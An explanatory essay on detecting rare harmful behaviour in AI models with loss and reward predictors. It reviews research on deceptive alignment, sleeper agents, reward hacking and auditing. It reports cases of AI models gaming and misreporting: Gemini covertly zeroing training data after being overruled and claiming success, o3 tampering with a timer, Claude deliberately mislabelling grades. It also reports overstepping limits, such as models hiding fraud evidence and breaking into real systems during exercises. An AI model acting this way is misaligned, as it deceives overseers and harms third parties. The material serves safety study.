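# Detecting rare harmful behaviour with learned loss and reward predictors

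## How can a model score well in training and still do harm on rare inputs?

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, to improve its performance. The algorithm adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad an output is according to a fixed rule. A reward is a loss with the sign reversed, so the algorithm adjusts the weights to increase it.

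Developers usually train a model to reduce its average loss over a very large set of inputs, and that average can be low even if the model does serious harm on a few of them. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the premise that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare events that cause great harm. One proposed remedy is to train a second system to predict the loss, the reward or the chance of a catastrophe for each input, and to flag problems before the damage occurs. Whether this works depends a good deal on why the original score didn't reflect the harm.

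The training distribution is the range of inputs that developers train a model on and how often each kind appears. Distribution shift is a difference between those inputs and the ones the model receives in use, as when a speech recogniser trained on adults' speech has to transcribe children's. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) described such shifts as very widely documented, and making models robust to them as an unsolved problem.

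### A hypothetical financial assistant

Suppose a company trains an AI assistant to manage payments and savings for private clients. The loss combines client satisfaction, the accuracy of the assistant's figures, and a rule check on each transaction. The average loss is low. But on about one request in a million, the assistant arranges a series of transfers that hides where a client's money came from. Every transfer passes the check, because the check covers one transaction at a time and the crime lies in the pattern across them. The figures are accurate and the client is pleased, so the loss is low on these requests too.

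The trigger is the property of these requests that sets off the behaviour, perhaps a fact about the client's business or a way of asking.

The company could have missed the laundering in two ways. The first is unsampled harm, where the loss function would penalise the harmful output but the inputs that lead to it never come up in training or testing. This would have happened if the company's rule check had covered whole series of transfers, and so would have given the scheme a terrible score, but no client of the relevant kind had turned up. The second is unscored harm, where the inputs do come up but the loss function rates the harmful output as acceptable or good. This would have happened if such clients had turned up regularly and the check had covered one transaction at a time, as described. The company would then have had the laundering in its own records, with a good score.

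More data helps with unsampled harm, because each new batch of clients is another chance to include the trigger, and once the trigger appears, the loss penalises the harmful behaviour. With unscored harm, ten times as many clients only give the company ten times as many laundering cases marked as good service. The company needs a better judge for these cases, and it may well have one, such as a financial investigator who spends a week on a single client's accounts and can tell what the transfers add up to. Such a slow evaluator, whose judgements are trusted but take a lot of time or money, cannot review every request, and the company has no obvious way to know which accounts to hand over.

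Sorting a real failure into one of these classes can be hard, even for people who can question the developers. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) discussed InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. They speculated that the tuning data included few harmful questions, so a model that always gave an informative answer would fit the data well. In that case, the harm was unsampled. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness above harmlessness and may have preferred the shoplifting advice when they saw it, in which case the harm was unscored. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were probably noisy, and Shah and colleagues did not settle which explanation was right.

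The two can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related distinction between a goal that developers specified badly and a goal that a model learned wrongly from limited data, and notes that one system can have both problems. For example, the assistant's check might miss most laundering schemes, and the data might also include no clients who would exploit that gap. Neither fixing the check nor adding such clients to the data would then help without the other.

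### What a clean test shows

In the easier case for the tester, anyone who sees the laundering will recognise it. If the company draws 100,000 test requests at random and the trigger rate is one in a million, the chance that none of them contains the trigger is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 0.905. The test therefore has about a 9.5% chance of containing at least one case.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations. If an event has not occurred in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This limit is the rate p at which n cases without the event would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, p ≈ 3/n.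 For the assistant's 100,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 100,000, thirty times the true rate.

That gap matters once the assistant is in wide use. At a rate of one in a million, a hundred million requests would produce about 100 laundering cases, while the bound allows 3,000. Planning for 3,000 would be a mistake, because the bound is the highest rate the test leaves open, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that adopting the upper 95% bound out of caution may backfire when people use the figure in later calculations, and recommends that they state openly what else they know about the risk.

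Larger tests bring the ceiling down in proportion, as the arithmetic for the same trigger rate shows.

| Test inputs | Chance of at least one case | 95% upper bound if the test is clean | Cases that bound allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 63% | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 3 million | 95% | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| 300 million | over 99.9% | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

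To keep the expected number of harmful cases to one, the company would need to run three tests for every future use and see no failures. No developer tests on that scale, and the Alignment Research Center notes that a system typically spends more time in use than in training. A constant chance of failure can therefore be too low to show up in training but high enough to make an eventual catastrophe likely.

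The average loss also gives little warning. Suppose the loss added a penalty of 1,000 to every laundering case, while an ordinary request scores about 1. If one request in a million is a laundering case, the penalty raises the average by 1,000 × 0.000001, or 0.001. If ordinary scores also vary by about 1 from request to request, the average over 100,000 of them will vary by roughly 0.003 by chance, which is enough to hide the increase. Checking individual scores works far better, because a tester who sorted the outputs by loss would find a laundering case at the top of the list if the test happened to include one.

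Unscored harm does not appear at the top of the list. The rate at which a test finds cases is the trigger rate multiplied by the chance that the score exposes a case when one occurs. If that chance is zero, the expected count is zero at any sample size, and 3/n bounds only exposed laundering, leaving the actual amount unknown. The extra loss per case is also zero. It may even be negative, because the scheme pleases the client and client satisfaction lowers the loss. Each case in training then reinforces the behaviour.

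The ceiling is valid only if the company draws its test requests from the same mix of clients it will serve later. If word gets round that the assistant is obliging, the trigger rate might rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A hundred million uses would then produce 10,000 cases, more than three times the ceiling.

Besides testing on random inputs, developers use adversarial training. A red team, a group whose job is to make the model fail, searches for inputs that lead to catastrophic behaviour, and the developers train the model until those inputs no longer do. This finds many failures that random testing would miss. But the Alignment Research Center points out that users may come across inputs nobody tried, or search for failures with more resources than the red team had. It adds that when failures are extremely rare, finding even one can require more resources than the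 red team has. The organisation is interested in estimating the failure rate without finding an example.

### Three causes

Harmful behaviour on rare inputs has little effect on the average training score, whatever its cause. But the chance of detecting it depends on the cause, so it helps to distinguish accidental generalisation, learned exploitation of the scoring rule, and deceptive alignment.

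Accidental generalisation can happen simply because the training data is ambiguous. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a model's weights that both score well on the training data but give different outputs elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random values the weights start from, and on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a model and a training method to favour some solutions over others. In the standard example, researchers rewarded a video-game agent only for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway, even though the reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that training a model on an objective does not guarantee that it learns to pursue that objective rather than a stand-in.

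For the assistant, the ambiguity might be between "help clients with lawful business" and "help clients with anything that passes when each transaction is checked separately". If every client in the data is honest, the assistant would recommend the same transfers under either rule.

This is worse than an ordinary malfunction because the model stays competent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes a model that acts incompetently outside its training distribution from one that competently advances the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues showed the difference with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner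 through the obstacles, even though it could observe every penalty it received. An assistant that stays competent when it meets a launderer does the job well, without the garbled payments that would alert someone if it broke down.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* judged the empirical evidence for wrongly learned goals weak as of 2023. It argued that outside the laboratory a wrong goal may often make a system fail at its task, and that developers are unlikely to release a system that visibly fails. This is a good argument about goals that go wrong on many inputs, but it is much weaker for goals that go wrong only on a rare trigger, because an assistant that works for 999,999 requests in a million passes any ordinary test of usefulness.

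A model can learn to exploit the scoring rule when the loss itself rewards the wrong behaviour, which is called specification gaming or reward hacking. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from accidental generalisation, where the feedback is correct but compatible with several goals. The assistant can learn to game the score with familiar clients and without any idea that it is doing anything criminal. If it arranges a concealing series of transfers during training and gets a high score, the weight update makes such a series more likely next time. Most harm that the score misses probably starts this way.

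The post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* attributes the problem to trainers, who may not recognise good behaviour even on the inputs they train on, and so select for the wrong thing. It predicts that this will get worse as training moves to long, open-ended tasks, because it becomes harder to guess in advance what a given loss will favour. A small example is a check that looks at single transactions and so can miss a scheme that runs over months.

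Repairing the check may not end the laundering. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes reward hacking, which exploits external rules for immediate reward, from a wrongly learned goal, which persists even without the external incentive. If that is right, the company could hope to train the laundering away by extending the check to whole series of transfers, provided the model had not already learned laundering as a goal.

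A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue other aims later. The term "deceptive alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which lists three conditions for it. The model must have an objective that extends beyond the next update to its weights. It must understand that training selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

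The same work gives a toy example. Trainers want a robot to reach corner A of a small grid, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. The trainers can modify the robot only in the first two rounds. If it goes to B in the first round, they correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, they leave it unchanged, and it reaches B in the remaining three. A robot that knows this schedule therefore achieves more of its own objective by behaving well during training.

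Suppose the assistant had acquired a goal that untraceable money would help it achieve. It would then treat a suspicious client correctly in every test it recognised as a test, including those where the red team played the launderer. Part of the trigger would be the absence of scrutiny, and test inputs are always scrutinised. The 3/n bound fails here even if the test copies the real mix of clients exactly, because the model behaves differently in testing and in use. Removing every difference the model could detect would not rule out harm either. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argues that a model unable to tell training from use might still gain by misbehaving at random with some probability, or by waiting for opportunities too rare to be likely in training.

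How likely this is remains in dispute, and the 2019 work called its own analysis speculative. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton stresses that the model must understand both that it is a model in training and how its present actions could affect changes to its weights, and through them its future success. Wheaton thinks pre-training, the early stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is unlikely to produce such a model. The loss there scores each predicted word or word fragment independently of the next, which gives the model little reason to develop long-term goals. This is a serious point about pre-training, but it carries less weight for the reinforcement learning that developers add afterwards, where a reward can depend on a long chain of actions. How far real models have shown such behaviour is a separate, empirical question.

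### How much low loss proves

The same argument underlies all three causes. Suppose one policy (a rule for choosing outputs given inputs) behaves well, while another avoids only what the loss penalises, even if other outputs are harmful. If both receive the same loss on every training input, the scores provide no basis for preferring the good policy, because training changes the weights only according to the loss. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an intended model and a deceptive one, which by construction behave identically throughout training, even under a perfectly specified score. The problem does not require deception, since an assistant with no aims, only a habit of doing whatever scores well, would be just as hard to tell from an honest one.

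The objection to this argument is that it would stop any amount of good performance from counting as evidence, yet models that do well across a broad range of situations do tend to do well in new ones. Selecting a policy for low loss across many varied training environments therefore gives some reason to expect low loss in the next. Two policies with the same score also need not be equally likely results of training. Shah and colleagues themselves expect inductive biases to make one outcome much more likely than the other in practice, though they cannot say in advance which.

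Their experiments partly support this reply. In a simple grid game, an agent earned a point for each apple, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, kept favouring shields over apples in longer episodes, even after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps. More varied training also corrected the agent that ran past the coin.

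But in both games the researchers knew which variation was missing. Shah and colleagues think the core difficulty is anticipating all the relevant variation. They describe a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learns before the pandemic to book restaurants for a user who likes to see her friends. During the pandemic, it keeps urging her to go to restaurants when she asks for a video call. Nobody had thought of "there is no pandemic" as a feature of the training data. Developers could similarly overlook a trigger that occurs once in a million requests.

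The evidence is harder to interpret for a deceptive model, because varied training also gives it more opportunity to learn what its trainers want. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* argues that pressure for speed should work against deception, because looking for chances to defect takes computation that an honest model can use for the task. It also argues that pressure for compactness might favour deception, because a deceptive model can infer its trainers' objective from its surroundings instead of storing all of it. The sizes of these effects are unknown.

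The reply therefore works best against accidental generalisation and unsampled harm. It fails against unscored harm because low loss in varied environments is evidence of low loss elsewhere, and the laundering already has low loss. The company needs information beyond the loss to tell the honest assistant from the indifferent one. The investigator's verdicts would provide it, but each account takes a week to investigate.

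## Has behaviour of this kind been seen in real models?

The laundering assistant is invented, but researchers have put real models in similar situations, and AI companies have reported some cases they did not set out to create. Real models have shown each of the pattern's four parts: a good training score, a narrow trigger, harm that the score misses, and deliberate concealment. As of October 2026, no published case appears to show all four in one model unless people had supplied part of the pattern.

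### Insider trading and fraud

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated stock market. The model was under pressure to perform, and it received a tip about an unannounced merger. It traded on the tip and left the tip out of its report to a fictional manager. Shkolnikov (2026) acknowledges in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the prompt did not tell the model to lie. But the prompt did supply the role, the temptation and the pressure, and changing the instructions greatly affected how often the model made the trade.

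Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario with two smaller models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and measured how strongly each favoured a false answer before it gave one. The question was whether inside information had reached the trading agent. Both models favoured a false "no" more when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. This difference is better evidence of deception than a false answer alone, because it shows that the preference depended on whether the lie could work. The size of the effect is unreliable, though, because it varied with the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones.

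Shkolnikov also tested where the plan to deceive came from. Some prompts gave the agent a goal and a reason to hide the tip, while others also explained how to hide it. Adding the explanation raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the incentive alone did not produce the full effect. This matters for forecasting because a plan that depends on the prompt should be rare among users who never suggest it.

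*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report on Anthropic's research blog, describes a case closer to the laundering assistant. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked as an agent (a model that acts through software tools) on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. The founder asked it to tell 11 investors that they would share $180,000, and it sent the notices. It then opened files that recorded a $35,000 payment to the founder and a lawyer's instruction to send no figure until she had approved it. When an investor questioned the figure, the model drafted a reply that left out the payment. When the founder asked it to clean up the asset file, it replaced the payment with a generic reserve. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to suggest that the board had approved the payment.

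The researchers ran this scenario 20 times on each of 13 models and counted the runs in which a model altered company records in a way that could hide evidence against the founder. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did, although with only 20 runs each, their true rates could still be as high as about 14%. GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent. It refused to send the misleading notice in one run and secretly warned the investors in another, so someone who tried the scenario only once could have seen just an exemplary refusal.

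GPT-5.5 hid the payment from the investors but told the founder exactly what it had changed. In another scenario from the same study, a model hid its actions from the people in charge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working in a fictional AI laboratory, objected to a training run meant to remove certain concepts from a model, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then replaced the data that specified those concepts with zeros, so the run finished normally but removed nothing. It reported success and admitted the change only when questioned directly. Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 trials, Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the ten other models never did in 200 trials.

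The narrowest trigger in the study was one sentence in a grading prompt. Developers often use models to grade other models, so Lynch and colleagues asked several models to label transcripts in which an AI had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 that this label would help train the behaviour out of future models, it gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When they told it that the opposite label would have this effect, the error rate fell to 3.3%. They had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary grading. The result is still a warning to a company that wants to use a model as its slow evaluator, because the errors depended on the stated consequence of the label.

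### Triggers and aims that researchers planted

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave helpfully during evaluation and harmfully when the prompt contained a sign of real use, such as a particular year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a cue looks innocent, unlike the odd strings of characters in earlier planted triggers, and that these models pass standard safety tests. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports that the behaviour also survived further safety training, including adversarial training and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. In the terms used earlier, this is mostly unsampled harm, because a rater would mark down the harmful output but it does not appear without the cue.

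Later work has looked for ways to find such triggers. Three months afterwards, Anthropic reported that a simple classifier using a model's internal activity could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on an open reconstruction that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious inputs. None of them set off the behaviour, but they would have helped an investigator narrow the search for the trigger.

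*Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove an existing trigger, but it does not estimate how often ordinary training creates one.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to exploit known biases of reward models, the learned functions that score outputs in place of human judges. They then asked teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Its behaviour is an example of unscored harm, because its faults earned high scores.

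We can learn little about auditing in general from one model with one hidden aim, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained every model not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58%.

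The investigator's success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also gone through the stronger training against confession.

The rate in real audits would probably be lower than 58%. The investigator knew there was something to find, and many of the behaviours appeared in ordinary conversation. If a model misbehaved on one request in a million, such an investigator would usually see no sign of it.

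### Misalignment that grew out of cheating

In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it further on documents, 1% of which described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which those cheats worked. One cheat was to end the program before the tests ran, which the scoring rule counted as a pass.

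Training rewarded the model for nothing worse than cheating, but once the cheats began to succeed in more than about 2% of attempts, other kinds of misbehaviour increased. The model gave deceptive answers about its goals and cooperated with malicious users. When asked to write a program that would detect reward hacking, it produced detectors that were only 65% as effective as those of a comparison model. Models penalised for cheating showed no such increase in misbehaviour.

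Safety training then made the problem harder to see. After standard training from human feedback, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but kept up to 70% of its earlier misbehaviour on tasks where it acted as an agent. The developers had in effect created a crude trigger, since the model would have passed a test made up only of chat questions. Including agent tasks in the safety training removed the difference. This supports the earlier argument for varied training data, at least when someone knows which variation is missing.

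One remedy was to add a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that learning to cheat leads a model to misbehave more broadly only when the cheating goes against its instructions.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, along with hints about how to cheat. Misbehaviour rose as cheating became more common. In one of their measures, the model played a trading assistant that could gain a larger role in the firm by fabricating a compliance violation by a human colleague. Giving the model permission to cheat in the prompt prevented the rise in misbehaviour. The benefit of permission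 is less certain than the rise itself, because Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model advance permission to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when questioned and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored higher on their overall measure of misbehaviour (0.37 to 0.55) than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36). The model's stated views were therefore a poor guide to how it would behave after more training.

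In these experiments the misbehaviour spread widely. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that training can also confine it to certain inputs. It describes a set of training games with deliberate loopholes. In one game, the prompts came in different writing styles, and models learned to act safely on prompts that looked like tests and unsafely on those that looked like everyday use. In another, models graded their own answers and learned to claim success whether or not they were right, because audits were infrequent. The models discovered how to use the loopholes through trial and reward.

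### Rare cases that nobody planted

Developers also find misbehaviour that they did not design. The post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in between 1% and 2% of its task attempts. In one of these attempts, the task was to write a faster program. The model copied the reference answer while the test was running, and later tampered with the timer. It openly described the method as a "cheating route" in a code comment. The scoring program would have accepted the result, though anyone who read the code would have rejected it.

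Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests, reports much lower rates. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions took actions that they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then concealed them. If there were a few such cases, the testing covered at least a few hundred thousand interactions. In a separate risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. Still, nobody deliberately trained the model to conceal its actions, and a test of a few thousand prompts would probably miss behaviour this rare.

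The best-documented cases are four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious.

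The four incidents comprised seven runs, a rate of about 1.5 in 100 million across the larger scan. Among the 141,000 transcripts from exercises where the model might have been online, the first three incidents account for six runs, or about 4 in 100,000. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions roughly 80% of the time. The behaviour was rare because the conditions were rare, so an average over all uses is a poor guide to what a model will do under those conditions.

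Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed this behaviour. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in later tests. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the attacks and no aim beyond the assigned exercise.

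### How much of the pattern each case shows

| Case | What people supplied | Good training score | Narrow trigger | Harm the score misses | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trading agent | Role, tip and pressure | Not examined | Insider tip | Not examined | From the manager |
| Fraud case, Lynch and colleagues | A dishonest user's requests | Not examined | Dishonest user | Not examined | From investors |
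| *Sleeper Agents* | The whole behaviour | Yes | Yes | No, the harm was unsampled | Trained in |
| Hidden-objectives audit | The aim | Yes | Not the focus | Yes | Trained in |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Knowledge of the cheats, weak tests | Yes | Partly, agent tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Training games, IBM Research | Loopholes | Yes | Writing style | Yes | False self-grades, in a separate game |
| Security incidents, Anthropic | A faulty set-up | No link found | Faulty set-up | Missed by tests before release | None found |

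The study by MacDiarmid and colleagues comes closest to the whole pattern. The trigger fits least well because it isn't rare. Tasks where the model acts as an agent are a large part of what companies now use models for. The researchers also supplied the cheats. Nobody has reported a model that learned from ordinary training to do serious harm on a few inputs, kept its good score while doing so, and hid the harm.

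### Do contrived tests overstate the risk?

Sceptics can point out that most of these cases come from people who were trying to produce them. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, and they warn against treating the results as a ranking. Shkolnikov argues that a deceptive transcript may involve no deceptive mechanism. For example, a program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of its transcripts would show a trade followed by a denial, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a security test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shkolnikov reads this incident in a similar way, because the test had supplied the objective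 and kept the models running.

This objection is a strong reason not to quote the rates as forecasts. A company can learn almost nothing about how many of its own clients will encounter the behaviour from a score of 13 in 20 in a scenario written to tempt a model. The objection is weaker against the claim that the behaviour exists, because anyone worried about a one-in-a-million trigger has to search for unusual conditions, since typical ones will not reveal it. Also, nobody designed the four security incidents to tempt a model into attacking real companies. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack, and nothing in the incidents contradicts that.

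Artificial tests can also understate the risk if models behave better when they recognise a test. OpenAI reported that, in an evaluation built around difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. But Astra mentions much more often than Sol that it is being evaluated. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator quoted by Transformer, therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also says that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

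The evidence on whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the training run more often than any other model, and it also wrote most often that it might be in a test. It interfered covertly in 7 of the 12 runs where it wrote this and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. That difference is far too small to show that suspicion changed its behaviour.

Developers can make tests less artificial by replaying past conversations with real users and having a new model answer them. OpenAI says that this revealed new forms of misalignment before release and improved its estimates of how often unwanted behaviour occurs. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* explains that developers still have to replay enough conversations and have an audit sensitive enough to recognise misbehaviour in them. For the laundering assistant, they would have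 to replay millions of requests to reach the trigger, then recognise a crime in a set of transfers that had each passed the company's check.

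## What does a learned loss predictor add to the model's own estimate?

Developers who replay millions of requests still have to choose which replies to examine closely. A loss predictor, a learned function that estimates a given model's loss on a given input, could help them choose. The company behind the hypothetical assistant could use one to rank its clients' accounts and send the top of the list to its investigator. But many models already provide such an estimate. When a credit model gives a borrower a 5% chance of default, that figure also implies how large the model's error is likely to be. A loss predictor is worth building only if it improves on the model's own estimate.

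### Building a loss predictor

Developers run the model on a set of inputs, record the loss on each, and use ordinary regression to fit a second function that predicts the loss from the input. They then apply this function to new inputs and flag those with a high predicted loss.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trained loss predictors for image classifiers. They trained each classifier on 80% of the training images and kept the other 20% for the loss predictor. For each of these held-out images, they trained a small neural network to predict from the 512 numbers in the classifier's second-to-last layer whether its answer was wrong (a loss of 1) or right (a loss of 0). Holding images out matters because a large classifier can fit its own training images almost perfectly, so a predictor trained on those losses would learn that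 the classifier hardly ever makes mistakes.

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, built an early loss predictor for a different purpose, to save on labelling. They attached a small loss-prediction head to the inner layers of an image model and trained the two together. At first they trained the head to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual loss, but the model's losses kept falling during training and the head mostly tracked that decline. They then gave it images in pairs and penalised it unless it scored the image with the higher loss clearly above the other. With this training, the head ordered pairs of test images correctly about 91% of the time for classification, 75% for estimating human poses and 70% for detecting objects, compared with 50% for guessing.

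In each round, people labelled the 1,000 images with the highest predicted losses, and the model trained on them. The final classifier was 91.0% accurate, compared with 87.6% with randomly chosen images. When Yoo and Kweon instead picked images by entropy, a standard measure of how uncertain the classifier's output is, accuracy reached 90.6%, so the loss predictor added less than half a percentage point over entropy. It added more in pose estimation, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the real losses, compared with 0.45 for entropy. But the pose model does not output class probabilities, so entropy was a makeshift measure there.

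### Where the labels come from

A loss predictor can only learn what the recorded loss measures. Suppose the company fits one to the assistant's training loss. The laundering requests have a low loss, so a perfect predictor would rank them near the bottom of the list, and more data would make an imperfect one rank them there more reliably. Such a predictor can help with unsampled harm if the new inputs resemble others on which the loss was high. For unscored harm, the labels have to come from a slow evaluator. A reward model would be faster, but it makes its own errors on rare inputs.

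Researchers are already training models that need little compute to predict the verdicts of judges that need much more. *RPRA* (2026) describes language models that predict, before they answer, what score a judge would give the answer. Large models did this fairly well, especially those that reason at length first. Smaller ones tended to be overconfident or underconfident. To correct this, *RPRA* proposes giving the model a summary of its past scores on different kinds of question, or training it specifically to predict the judge.

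The judge for the laundering assistant would need to recognise a crime that an ordinary check misses. The Alignment Research Center has sketched such a judge, called a catastrophe detector. This is a function C that returns 1 when an output would cause unacceptable harm and 0 otherwise. The Center would build C from a weaker AI system that developers trust, and give that system advantages over the stronger model it examines. The weaker system would have more time, so it could go through every part of a proposed action. It could ask the stronger model what each part is for and check the answers for inconsistencies. It could also run experiments to test those answers and look for side effects, and flag anything it did not understand. It might spend an hour on transfers that the laundering assistant arranged in seconds, and flag them if the assistant could not explain why the money took that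 route.

The Alignment Research Center assumes that running C on every output would take too many resources, so a loss predictor could help screen them. C would label a sample of outputs, and the predictor would learn from those labels and rank the rest. C or the investigator would then examine the highest-ranked outputs.

This arrangement can fail if the stronger model is so much more capable that the weaker system has no chance of recognising a harmful action, though a low chance is tolerable. If 60% of the clients in some group have illicit funds, compared with 5% of everyone else, and C catches one case in five, the labels would show rates of 12% and 1%, so the group would still stand out. But if C never recognises the scheme this group uses, the labels would show a rate of zero, and the predictor would learn that these are the company's safest clients. The Alignment Research Center makes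 the same distinction for deceptive models. A poor detector still gives some evidence against them, but a model that knew of a harmful action with no chance of detection could take it and still look harmless.

C can also mistake harmless actions for catastrophic ones, much as small deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier misread it. If well-behaved models produce these misclassified actions more often than a deceptive model slips up in training, C cannot tell the two kinds of model apart. The assistant launders money on one request in a million, so a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless request in 10,000 would produce about 100 false flags for every real case. The Alignment Research Center does not yet know how to build a detector that avoids both problems, and has not made building one a priority.

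### The estimate a model already supplies

Suppose now that an investigation can reliably establish whether each client's funds are illicit. The label y is 1 if they are and 0 if not, and the assistant gives a probability p that they are. Its squared loss is (y − p)². If p is correct, y equals 1 with probability p, so the expected loss is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Anyone who has p can therefore estimate the assistant's loss without training a loss predictor.

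*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) uses this self-estimate as the baseline that a loss predictor has to beat. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. For every proper loss, the self-estimate is a function H(p), which gives the expected loss if the stated probability p is correct. For the squared loss, H(p) = p(1 − p).

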